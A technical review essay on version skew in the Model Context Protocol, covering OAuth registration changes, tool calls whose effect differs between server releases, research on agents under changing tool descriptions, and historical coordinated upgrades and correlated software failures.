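Desktop programs usually receive the authorization code at an address on the user's own machine, such as `http://localhost:3000/callback`. Under dynamic client registration, a client sends the authorization server a description of itself, including this address, and gets an ID in return. If the description has no `application_type`, a server that follows OpenID Connect uses the default value, `web`. It may then reject the localhost address, because a website wouldn't use one.

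Since July, MCP clients must send an `application_type`, which should be "native" for desktop programs. The maintainers call problems with this field a "common case" in their release candidate announcement, and the issue also reached at least one SDK's issue tracker. In May, jayaraman-venkatesan (2026) proposed a fix for the C# SDK that sends the correct type and raises an error if the developer combines "web" with a localhost address.

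An authorization server can introduce this failure while trying to follow the new rules. IdentityServer historically ignored `application_type`, and DeCock recommends that operators now use it to check redirect URIs. The sample code treats a missing field as "web" and then requires HTTPS. An operator who adopts it would start rejecting older desktop clients that could previously register, because they send no type and use plain HTTP on localhost. Accepting localhost from clients that send no type would avoid this, but the check would be looser.

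### From dynamic registration to a file on the web

MCP's maintainers have gradually withdrawn their support for dynamic registration. They recommended it in March and June 2025, made it optional in November, and deprecated it in July 2026, though they can't remove it for at least a year. According to Alpic, which helps companies build MCP apps, Google and GitHub don't support it, so developers who wanted to use those logins had to put another authorization server in front of them.

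The replacement is a client ID metadata document, a small JSON file that the client's developer publishes at an address such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. That address is the client's ID. The file contains the ID, the client's name and its permitted redirect URIs. When a user logs in, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that it lists the redirect URI in the request. The client needs no prior contact with the authorization server.

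A client that supports only dynamic registration will fail with an authorization server that supports only metadata documents, and vice versa. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page therefore gives clients an order to follow: use an existing registration, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and finally ask the user to enter an ID by hand. A client that drops dynamic registration early will have to ask more users to enter an ID.

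The format of the document isn't final either. MCP's July revision cites draft 00 of the standard, but draft 02 of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) had been published three weeks earlier. Two developers could therefore both support "metadata documents" while following different drafts.

Even with metadata documents, another program on the user's computer could still present the chat program's public ID and wait for the code on localhost. The redirect URI would match the one in the file, and the authorization server has no other way to tell the programs apart, so MCP recommends that it show the user an extra warning.

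### Credentials sent to a new issuer

A client has to keep track of which authorization server issued each stored registration. Suppose the client saves its ID and secret under the file store's address, and the company then moves to a new authorization server. The client sends the old credentials to the new server, which doesn't recognize them, and the login fails. If an attacker has taken over the file store and changed its metadata, the client may send the attacker a working secret.

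The July revision requires clients to save credentials under the issuer's name and never send them to a different issuer. When the issuer changes, the client must register again, or show an error if somebody set up the original registration by hand. A client that uses a metadata document doesn't need to register again, because its ID works with every authorization server and each server fetches the document when it needs it.

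### Repeated requests for permission

A change in scope rules can trap an older client in a loop of authorization requests. Suppose a November client holds a token with `files:read` and tries to save a document, and the server refuses because the operation needs `files:write`. The November revision recommended that servers include the client's existing scopes in this reply, so a client could request whatever the reply listed. The July revision lets servers list only the scopes the current operation needs and makes the client responsible for adding those it requested before. A November client that still requests only the listed scopes can gain `files:write` but lose `files:read`, then face the reverse problem the next time it reads a file.

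If a November client meets a server that uses this freedom, it requests only `files:write` and gets a new token without read access. The next read fails, so the client requests `files:read` and gets a token without write access. The user has to approve each exchange, and an agent that alternates between reading and writing may stop when it reaches its retry limit. A July client with a November server doesn't have this problem because it combines both scopes itself.

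Under the July rule, a client in a long job can keep requesting permissions the agent no longer needs. If an agent once needed permission to delete a file, the client will include that permission whenever it later requests more, even if the agent never deletes anything again. The authorization server can refuse to renew the permission, but the client has no rule for when to stop requesting it.

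## Can a call that is valid in both versions do different things?

A user who approves a tool call usually sees its name and arguments, which don't identify the release of the tool that will run it. Two releases can treat the same arguments differently. The `timeout` of 30 that could mean seconds or milliseconds was invented, but Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real examples in published MCP servers. One call creates a private code repository under one release and a public one under another.

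### From the descriptor to the handler

An operator may replace a server after an agent forms a call but before the call runs. The host first shows the model a tool descriptor, which consists of the tool's name, description and input schema, and the model writes arguments to suit it. Later, the host, or a gateway behind it, sends the call to a handler. In between, the host may ask the user for permission or reconnect after a fault. If the host asks for permission at six in the evening and the user answers the next morning, the operator may have installed a different release overnight.

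An ordinary `tools/call` request doesn't identify the descriptor that the model read. The protocol revision doesn't identify the tool's release, and `serverInfo` is only for display. A server can notify the client that its tool list has changed, but the notification doesn't alter a call the model has already written, and it doesn't help if both releases have the same descriptor. Kim and Kang call the problem schema-epoch drift, where an epoch is a descriptor plus the handler and settings behind it.

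### Private in one release, public in another

GitHub's MCP server has a `create_repository` tool with an optional `private` field. In version 1.3.0, leaving the field out creates a public repository. GitHub's developers changed the default in June 2026, so in version 1.4.0 the same omission creates a private one. A model that reads the 1.4.0 descriptor and wants a private repository can therefore correctly write:

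```
"name": "create_repository",
"arguments": { "name": "project-x" }
```

If the operator goes back to 1.3.0 before the call runs, the repository will be public. Kim and Kang confirmed this without creating a real repository, by running both unmodified releases against a program that recorded their requests. When the call included `private: true`, both releases requested a private repository.

They found the same kind of change in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 added an option for public network access, which is off by default, while beta.31 always requests a resource with public access enabled. Setting the option explicitly may not help, because beta.31 doesn't read it. If beta.31 ignores unknown arguments, a call that sets public access to off would still request a resource with it enabled.

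In two other servers, the relevant descriptor didn't change at all:

| Server | Newer release | Older release, same call | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 1.4.0 and 1.3.0 | Requests a private repository | Requests a public repository | Changed |
| Azure, beta.32 and beta.31 | Requests public access off | Requests public access on | Changed |
| Reference Git server, 2025.12.18 and 2025.11.25 | Rejects the argument | Treats the argument as a Git option and creates a file | Same |
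| DBHub, 0.22.6 and 0.22.2 | Refuses to write in read-only mode | Changes the database | Same |

The Git and DBHub changes were security fixes. The developers corrected the handler and had no reason to edit the description, since the tool now did what the description had always implied. Fetching the tool list again before every call would therefore not reveal the change to a client.

All four reversals occur when a call written for a newer release runs on an older one. The maintainers made each tool safer in the newer release, so the danger arises when an operator rolls back an update or still has old copies in service. An ordinary upgrade can also change a call's meaning, but a user who wanted a public repository and got a private one can easily make it public.

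The settings behind a handler can also change a call's meaning. In another test, with the OpenClaw server, a model sent a request to list the tasks in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same request went to a different session and returned that session's task.

### A call that waits for permission

Kim and Kang also tested whether a commercial model and client would send a call prepared for an old version of a tool to the new version's handler. They built one artificial tool with an optional recipient. Under version 1 of its descriptor, omitting the recipient had a harmless effect. The model, gpt-5.6-sol, read that descriptor and called the tool with no arguments. While the client waited for permission, they switched the tool to version 2, which had a different default, and notified the client that the tool list had changed. The client kept the old arguments, and all 12 calls held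 this way produced the version 2 effect.

Six control calls, in which the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, had the intended effect, and two with stricter checks stopped before doing anything. The researchers chose the tool, the delay and the update, so the test shows that the failure can happen in a real client but doesn't estimate how often it does. They also produced the GitHub reversal by rolling back a group of servers and by running old and new copies side by side.

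Instructing the model to be careful helps only partly. In another control, the model wrote out safe values explicitly, but nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose schema it had read.

### Tying a call to a release

The remedy that Kim and Kang propose, formation-consistent dispatch, records which release the model wrote a call for. No other release may run the call unless the host approved that release for that particular call when the model formed it. For `project-x`, the process would be:

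1. Before a release goes into service, the operator registers the program, its settings and the services it depends on in a signed record. For supported tools, an analysis program also reads the source code and reduces the handler to rules. In 1.4.0, a missing `private` means true, and in 1.3.0 it means false.
2. When the host fetches the tool list, the gateway adds a signed credential to each descriptor, identifying the release behind it. The host removes the credential before the model sees the descriptor, and stores a copy of both.
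3. The model writes the call. The host saves it with the credential and a contract that limits what the call may do. In this case, it may create `project-x` in the user's account, and the repository must be private.
4. The host may add one successor, another release that could run the call if 1.4.0 is retired. The verifier applies the successor's rules to the exact arguments, and the result must stay within the contract. Version 1.3.0 fails for this call, but would pass if the model had written `private: true`.
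5. When the user approves, the gateway checks that 1.4.0 still accepts calls and reserves it for this one, in a single database transaction. The operator can't begin retiring the release between the check and the reservation.
6. The gateway may use the successor only after 1.4.0 has finished all its calls and somebody has settled any with an unknown outcome. If there is no successor, the call ends and the model has to write a new one.
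7. Just before the effect, a final check confirms that the program about to act is the one the gateway chose.

Without the sixth step, if the response to a `pay` call were lost, the gateway could pass the call to a second release, which might charge the customer again.

The fourth step depends on two inclusions:

```
what the release really does ⊆ what its rules predict ⊆ what the contract allows
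```

The verifier checks that everything the rules predict is within the contract. It assumes that the rules cover everything the handler might do, which the people who wrote and reviewed the analysis are responsible for ensuring.

After the model forms the call, the set of releases that may run it can shrink but never grow. Kim and Kang tested this with version 1.5.0 as the successor to 1.4.0. When the host had stored the certificate for 1.5.0 with the call, 1.5.0 ran the call in all three trials. When the same certificate arrived after the call was formed, 1.5.0 ran it in none of the trials. The restriction makes sense if the user or a security team approved particular programs as well as an effect, though it may seem too strict because 1.5.0 was equally safe in both cases. Kim and Kang accept that an operator could instead authorize any future release that meets the contract, and would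 then not need the restriction.

### Six pending calls

To compare their method with simpler policies, Kim and Kang formed two calls under GitHub 1.4.0 and retired that release before the calls ran, leaving only 1.3.0. One call included `private: true` and the other left the field out. They repeated each three times under each policy:

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls without the field completed | New approvals needed | Public repositories requested |
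|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reject the older release for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Accept the older release for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

The comparison was registered in advance, but with only two distinct calls the results follow almost directly from the policies' definitions. The table is more useful for comparing how many approvals the policies require. Allowing only the original release was just as safe as the new method and needed three more approvals. An operator with a few pending calls could reasonably choose that policy and ask the user again. The new method, which is more elaborate, would be more useful to a company with thousands of approved calls waiting when it retires a release.

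### What the remedy has to trust

Kim and Kang assume that whoever controls deployment and routing may be careless or hostile. They trust most of the other parts:

- The host has to keep an accurate record of what the model read and wrote.
- The gateway and the registry of releases have to check credentials and put competing decisions in order.
- The final check has to control the only route to the effect.
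- All the machines need a common clock for expiry dates and revocations.
- The people who register releases have to list every setting that could change what a tool does, and the people who write the analysis rules have to get them right.

If an operator forgets to register a setting, the mistake would be hard to detect, because a later change to that setting won't count as a new release and the gateway will keep approving calls.

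The researchers wrote rules for one operation in each of the four servers in the table above and tried them on eight releases of each server. The rules worked without edits for 29 of the 32 releases. In the other three, all from DBHub, the developers had moved the relevant code to another module, and the system failed safely by passing the releases to a human reviewer. The researchers selected releases surrounding known changes in these four operations, so the result doesn't predict how many MCP servers the method could handle.

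The method also needs an addition to MCP that both the host and the gateway must support, and it does not handle duplicate requests or malicious instructions in a tool's output, which need other safeguards. Speed is a smaller obstacle. On one machine, the basic check added about 0.03 milliseconds to a call. When several machines shared the registry, sequential calls took about 10 milliseconds longer, and with 32 concurrent requests the system handled about 63 per cent as many calls as an unprotected one.

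### When the wording changes

In Kim and Kang's Git and DBHub cases, the text stayed the same and the effect changed. In most research on how agents cope with changing tools, researchers instead alter what the model reads and try to keep what the tool does the same.

Tool descriptions change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examined 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools a server started with and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. In published packages, developers most often edited tool descriptions or added tools.

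Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark from 123 servers and 201 tasks. Many old versions no longer ran, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 write new ones. It made 11 kinds of edit, such as adding a tool or rewording a description, under instructions to preserve what the tools already did. Twelve models tried the tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of edits, and again after five. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. From the original servers to the fifth round, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4 per cent), while Claude Opus 4.6 fell about 5 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher after the edits, at 3.93, but it had failed most of the tasks from the start.

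In one example, the description of a train ticket tool's departure field originally said to enter a station's name or code. An edit added that another tool could look up the code. Before the edit, the agent searched for trains from Beijing to Shanghai by name and got all of them. Afterward, it looked up codes and searched between one station in each city, so it missed the other trains. Both calls were valid, and the tool handled each correctly. A conventional program would have made the same call as before, because it doesn't read the description.

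The agents in this benchmark read the new descriptors before they acted, so neither side was out of date. The results measure how sensitive models are to a tool's wording, and part of the drop may come from the tasks, which Liu and colleagues wrote and filtered to suit one version of each server. When they repeated the test with 50 real historical versions, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones. If newer versions were simply harder to use, the older ones should have produced better scores. It seems that scores can drop when a server is either older or newer than the version the task was written for.

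### Renamed parameters and extra tools

The best evidence that models tolerate harmless changes comes from *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026). The study tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks with three changes that left every tool's effect the same: outdated examples added to descriptions, renamed parameters, and an extra tool that resembled the right one. Renaming lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, the outdated examples by 1.3, and the extra tool by 4.7, nearly as much as all three changes together.

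They also tested a validator that checks each call against the schema and returns any errors to the model for one more attempt. On the same tasks, this raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.3 per cent, while simply running the model again raised it to only 72.7 per cent. Accuracy with the validator was higher than before the changes because it also caught mistakes unrelated to them. The changes broke 22 tasks that the model had previously got right. In 20 of these, the validator could detect the faulty call because it was invalid or incomplete.

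This is encouraging for renamed fields, but a validator would accept the `create_repository` call above under both releases. The study could hardly have found such a failure, because the researchers held the effects constant. They also designed the changes themselves, and most of the evidence comes from one family of models. GPT-4o-mini, tested on a different set of 200 tasks, lost only 2.5 points.

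### False descriptions

A description can also be wrong. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks of long professional and office tasks. It altered one of four things the agent read: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the earlier context or the tool descriptors. Each alteration removed information, added irrelevant material or introduced an error. On average, the models lost 21.8 per cent of their score on one benchmark and 26.4 per cent on the other.

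Only a quarter of these changes involved tools, so the averages are weak evidence about version skew. A smaller analysis of 67 edits to tool descriptors, all with one model, Hunyuan-3-High, is more relevant. Replacing a description with a false one lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while adding or removing a whole tool lowered it by only about five. The groups are small, so the 21.1-point drop amounts to about four tasks out of 19, and each five-point drop to about one task.

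The three studies disagree about which changes do the most damage:

| Change | Liu and colleagues (score out of 10) | Chattopadhyay and colleagues (percentage points) | Xu and colleagues (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description edited | −0.81 | −1.3 (outdated examples) | −21.1 (false description) |
| Parameters renamed | Not reported separately | −0.7 | Not reported separately |
| Tool added | −0.96 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
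| Tool removed | −0.13 | Not tested | −5.3 |

The kind of edit probably explains much of the difference. A model can detect a renamed field by comparing an outdated example with the schema next to it, but it has nothing to check a false description against. In one edit, Xu and colleagues changed the description of a file-reading tool to say it could read only certain types of file. The tool still worked and returned no error, so a model that relied on the description would not use it on other files.

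For the model, this resembles the Git and DBHub cases, because the description no longer matches what the tool does, whether somebody rewrote the description or changed the handler behind it. In these studies, the false descriptions are the closest thing to a changed effect, although they mostly cause an agent to fail at a task rather than do harm.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed after a change of any kind but had succeeded without it. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about any value or conclusion. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. They examined only failed runs, so the model may have expressed doubt more often in runs where it recovered.

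### Can a model absorb what a parser can't?

A language model can probably handle some mismatches that would defeat a rigid parser. A model that read both "completed" and `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, A2A's old and new names for one task state, would almost certainly recognise that they mean the same thing. The small loss from renamed parameters supports this, as does an experiment in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026). In some trials, a tool call returned an error as if a parameter had been renamed. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.2 per cent of those trials, and ended in the expected state about as often as they did without any fault.

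But the mismatch often doesn't reach the model, because the SDK's parser handles the protocol's own fields first and the model receives only what gets through. The model's tolerance for mismatches therefore applies mostly to tool descriptions, arguments, results and error messages, and depends on the host supplying up-to-date versions of them.

Tolerance can also turn an explicit error into an unnoticed change of meaning. Suppose a later release replaced `private` with a field called `visibility`, which defaulted to public, and rejected the old name. A conventional client would stop at the error, but a model with the old descriptor might remove the rejected field and try again. The server would then create a public repository, even though the user had asked for a private one.

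If a call's effect changes but the text doesn't, a model has no advantage over a parser when it forms the call. It can detect the change only afterwards, from the result.

### Errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan measured how often agents notice a bad result. Six models worked on 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. In most trials, the test software introduced one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a rejected parameter, or a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

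| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist, so some of the 58.8 per cent may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. Another model judged from the agent's words whether it had noticed the fault, so an agent that noticed but said nothing would count as having missed it. That model agreed with a human in about 86 per cent of the trials both had coded.

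Neither longer reasoning nor an instruction to check results helped models notice faults. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. When Kraishan told one pair of models to check every result, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. A short warning did help in earlier work that Kraishan cites, but those models only had to judge a single result and weren't in the middle of a longer task.

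Agents would probably notice a changed effect even less often than a wrong value. A wrong number may contradict something the agent saw earlier, as when a reported fuel level exceeds the size of the tank. A server that creates a public repository might return only a link, which looks the same whether the repository is public or private. If the reply includes the visibility, the agent may notice, but by then the repository is already public.

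Current tests largely miss this case. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents over MCP, defines 12 faults, including renamed fields, outdated values and malicious text. They all change what the agent reads or when it arrives. None of them makes a tool do something different and then report success.

Developers can also use a model to repair their code after an API changes, but the repair may be wrong without causing an error too. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one, Python's `sum()` became more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals that a company had already stored. For each task, the researchers assembled a set of possible repairs and ran them all. Of the wrong repairs, 41 per cent passed checks on typical inputs. Adding one input based on the release note reduced this to 6.5 per cent.

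That input was less effective when models wrote whole programs. For the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6-luna, it reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 71 to 48 per cent, though that model wrote few wrong programs. The equivalent test for `create_repository` would leave out `private` and then check who can see the result. A developer who tests only with `private: true` would get a private repository from both releases.

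## What happens when everyone upgrades together?

In Kim and Kang's tests, a request for a private repository could produce a public one because an older release was still in service when the call ran. If every operator had moved to the new release at once and deleted the old one, the call would have had only one meaning. In a coordinated upgrade, most of an ecosystem changes version at about the same time. The upgrade is a forced cutover if the old version stops working on a set date, and a coordinated release if suppliers bring out the new version together but the old one keeps working.

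### The ARPANET's deadline

The ARPANET, a computer network sponsored by the US Defense Department's research agency, began regular service around 1971 with a protocol called NCP. NCP didn't suit the radio and satellite networks the agency was also developing, so the agency replaced it with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, told each organization on the network to start converting its computers by January 1982 and said that NCP would go out of service on 1 January 1983.

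During 1982, some computers would run NCP, some TCP/IP and some both. A few of those with both acted as relays. To get a file from a computer on the other protocol, a user had to copy it to a relay and then to their own machine. Postel estimated the demand for relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only computers by the number of TCP-only ones. The forecast rose from 356 in January 1982 to 3,825 in September, then fell to zero on 31 December, when no computer would still depend on NCP. Computers with both protocols kept the forecast down. If the first 200 computers had split evenly between the two protocols, it would have been 10,000.

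The cutover was meant to remove a protocol that nobody still needed. This aim was realistic because the network had one main sponsor and only about 250 computers.

Postel wrote the plan fourteen months before the switch, so it lists faults already seen in early TCP/IP programs rather than what broke on the day. Some programs didn't verify the checksum, a number that reveals whether data arrived damaged, and some couldn't reassemble data that the network had split into pieces. These programs would have worked until damaged or split data arrived. Postel warned against such shortcuts ("DO NOT BE TEMPTED!"), but the fixed deadline probably encouraged them.

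### DNS Flag Day

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as `example.com` into network addresses. A program called a resolver sends a query to the server responsible for the name. Since 1999, resolvers have been able to add extra information to the query using an extension called EDNS, but some servers and firewalls ignored these queries. Resolver developers worked around this by making resolvers resend the query without EDNS.

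The workaround kept faulty servers reachable but was slow. Afnic, the French domain registry, explained that the workaround also made it hard to tell a server that was down from one that mishandled EDNS. An MCP client has the same problem when a server doesn't answer its `server/discover` probe.

According to the campaign page for DNS Flag Day, the makers of four resolvers and several large public DNS services agreed to drop the workaround on or around 1 February 2019. From then on, their resolvers would treat a server that didn't answer an EDNS query as dead. EDNS remained optional, and a server that correctly followed the original 1987 standard needed no changes. Domain owners could test their domains' readiness on the campaign page.

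Flag Day was only partly a cutover, because new resolver software had no effect until operators installed it. Dupuy (2019), in *Google Public DNS participation in DNS Flag Day*, reported that Google had removed the workaround from some of its resolvers that day, with more to follow. Finch (2019), in *Happenings in DNS*, wrote that Cambridge University planned to make the change later, with the next stable release of the resolver BIND. A domain could therefore fail through Google's updated resolvers but still work through Cambridge's.

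ISC, which makes the DNS server BIND, predicted in *DNS Flag Day* that faulty domains would gradually become slow, intermittent or unreachable. In a message to its users, ISC said it expected the trouble to be limited to older DNS servers, mostly Microsoft's, and overly strict firewalls.

The ARPANET's sponsor could set a deadline for the whole network. DNS Flag Day's organizers had no authority over the owners of faulty servers, but they didn't need the owners' consent because a few suppliers made or ran so many of the resolvers.

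### Ten weeks in the summer of 2026

Much of MCP also depends on a few suppliers, including the maintainers of its four main SDKs. They used this position to introduce the July 2026 revision without withdrawing earlier revisions.

The ten-week test period for the release candidate began on 21 May, but beta versions of the four SDKs arrived on 29 June, according to Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026). Developers who waited for them had only 29 days before the final release on 28 July.

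On release day, all four SDKs supported the new revision. AWS offered it in its Bedrock AgentCore service, Cloudflare supported it in its Agents SDK, and Google Cloud and Microsoft published statements of support. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub updated its server before the official date, which saved a database read on every request. Anthropic, which created MCP, wrote only that support was "rolling out across Claude products soon".

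The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, concluded that the ecosystem had adopted the revision "almost immediately". Most of its evidence comes from suppliers' announcements, which don't show how many clients and servers had switched. It later reported in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August. That figure doesn't separate old revisions from new ones, and OpenAI was making tools easier to find at the same time. The foundation also acknowledges that usage figures can't show where calls fail.

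### Why old clients kept working

The Model Context Protocol maintainers said the move to a stateless protocol "needed a clean break", but existing programs didn't have to switch on 28 July. Version 2 of the Python SDK supports every earlier revision as well as the new one. The maintainers also still fix critical bugs and security faults in version 1, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK* page. TypeScript clients still use the 2025 handshake by default.

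Server operators could also support both eras for a while. Cloudflare advises developers whose servers still depend on sessions to add a stateless route first and keep the old route beside it. They can remove the old route once clients have moved and existing sessions have ended. GitHub likewise added code to keep older clients working.

Upgrading an SDK can still change a program's behaviour if the SDK's defaults have changed. The C# SDK kept sessions by default in version 1 but runs without them by default in version 2 (Microsoft, 2026). An online shop that relied on the old default to store baskets could lose them after installing version 2, even if its basket code stayed the same.

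### An import error on release day

For some Python users, the release came close to a forced cutover. A Python package can require version 1.27 of `mcp` "or later" with no upper limit, and a fresh installation then normally picks the newest version. Before the release, the maintainers warned in Model Context Protocol's *Releases* that 84 per cent of the more than 10,000 packages that depend on `mcp` had no upper limit and would move to version 2 on the day it came out. The maintainers asked developers to add the limit `<2` until they had updated their code.

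Two of MCP's own reference servers, one for fetching web pages and one for telling the time, didn't have that limit. Aident AI's *Fix MCP Python SDK 2.0 McpError ImportError* describes what happened to them. Version 2 had renamed `McpError` to `MCPError`, so a fresh installation of either server stopped with an import error. The change of protocol wasn't to blame, since version 2 could still communicate under the old revisions. Users could restore the web server with one command:

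```
uvx --with "mcp<2" mcp-server-fetch
```

Zuplo notes that version 3 of FastMCP, a popular framework built on the SDK, wouldn't install version 2 of `mcp` because its developers had set an upper limit on the `mcp` version.

Other renames could cause failures later. According to the Model Context Protocol migration guide, Python code that reads a tool's `inputSchema` now raises an error because the SDK renamed the field to follow Python's usual naming style. The error appears only when that line runs, which could be in the middle of a user's request.

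Real Python (2026) called it MCP's most disruptive month since launch. The maintainers were still making corrections in October. Version 2.3.0 made header checks stricter, improved tool-call retries and changed OAuth timing, according to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The summary doesn't report any incidents caused by these faults.

### When two programs share an error

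The import error was obvious, but a coordinated upgrade can also spread an error that nobody notices, because programs that use the same library will all make the same mistake and remain consistent with one another.

Suppose a faulty new SDK writes and reads `ttlMs`, the lifetime of a stored tool list, in seconds instead of milliseconds. To have clients keep the list for five minutes, a server built with this SDK sends 300. A client built with the same SDK reads 300 as five minutes, so every test between them passes.

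Now a third program joins, whose developer followed the specification. As a client, it reads the server's 300 as 300 milliseconds and keeps fetching the list again. As a server, it correctly sends 300,000 for five minutes, but the faulty client reads this as seconds and keeps the list for about three and a half days. During that time the client may offer its model tools that no longer exist. An engineer who sees two programs agree and a third behave differently may well change the third, even though it is the correct one.

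An ambiguous sentence in the specification could have the same effect if several SDK developers misread it in the same way. Agreement between their SDKs would then be weak evidence that any of them was right.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers of safety-critical systems have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The usual case for this method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

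Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They gave the students one specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

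Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some overlap would happen by chance. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is:

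```
P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

P(none fails)        = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)
P(exactly one fails) = the sum over i of pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) for all j ≠ i
```

This predicts about 127 inputs in a million at the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed number was ten times as high.

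Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of those and 613 others. If the failures were independent, we would expect the two versions to share only about 0.3 failures (323 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000).

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after problems in an earlier experiment. They also limited their conclusion to the one programming problem they studied. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them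 had made inaccurate statements about it. According to Shape of Code, later researchers replicated the result, though the proportion of shared faults varied.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the main trial. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Most of the faulty versions calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

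Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. Among 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting can remove an error only if no other member of the group shares it.

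*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs.

### From missile interceptors to protocols

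The numbers don't apply directly to protocols, since MCP programs exchange messages rather than vote on an answer. But shared errors are probably a greater risk when many parties use one SDK, because two servers built with the same release have the same faults in that code, whereas Knight and Leveson's students each wrote their own. Even separately written SDKs might fail in the same ways if their developers used the same few coding models.

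Separate developers don't always make the same choice, though. MCP's eight SDKs used four different error codes for a missing resource. The code was a matter of convention, so developers could easily choose differently. The interceptor program, by contrast, involved difficult geometry, where people and models tended to make the same mistake.

An unclear specification can lead developers to the same interpretation or to different ones. Ron and colleagues traced one group of failures to an ambiguous rule for comparing angles, which one Gemini model interpreted differently from the reference program. Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much a shared specification contributes to developers making the same mistakes.

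Knight and Leveson also criticized two earlier experiments in which researchers assumed that two versions were correct whenever they agreed. A developer who tests an MCP client only against a server built with the same SDK makes the same assumption. An independently written set of expected answers, such as a conformance suite, could catch the `ttlMs` bug even if every available client and server had it.

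### One patch for everyone

A shared fault can be easier to fix than many separate ones. Everyone who hit the `McpError` problem saw the same message, could search for it and use the same one-line fix. When an SDK's maintainers fix a bug, every program that installs the new release gets the fix. If each company had written its own client, each would have to find and fix its own bugs.

This argument is strongest for failures that are easy to notice. With the `ttlMs` bug, users of the faulty SDK might see nothing wrong, and the first complaint could come from the one developer whose program was correct. Engineers sometimes use disagreement between programs to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe how two programs control the flaps and slats on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnects if their results differ too much. If both programs contain the same error, their results may match,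 and the system would then stay connected.

A patch also helps only if developers install it and, in some cases, switch it on. After the July release, the TypeScript SDK's maintainers added an option that makes a server accept only access tokens meant for it, according to Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It is off by default. Servers that use the SDK's token check without it could all accept a stolen token, unless their developers check the token's audience elsewhere. Requiring the option could lock out users wherever the authorization server ignores the `resource` parameter.

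## What happens when old and new versions run side by side for a long time?

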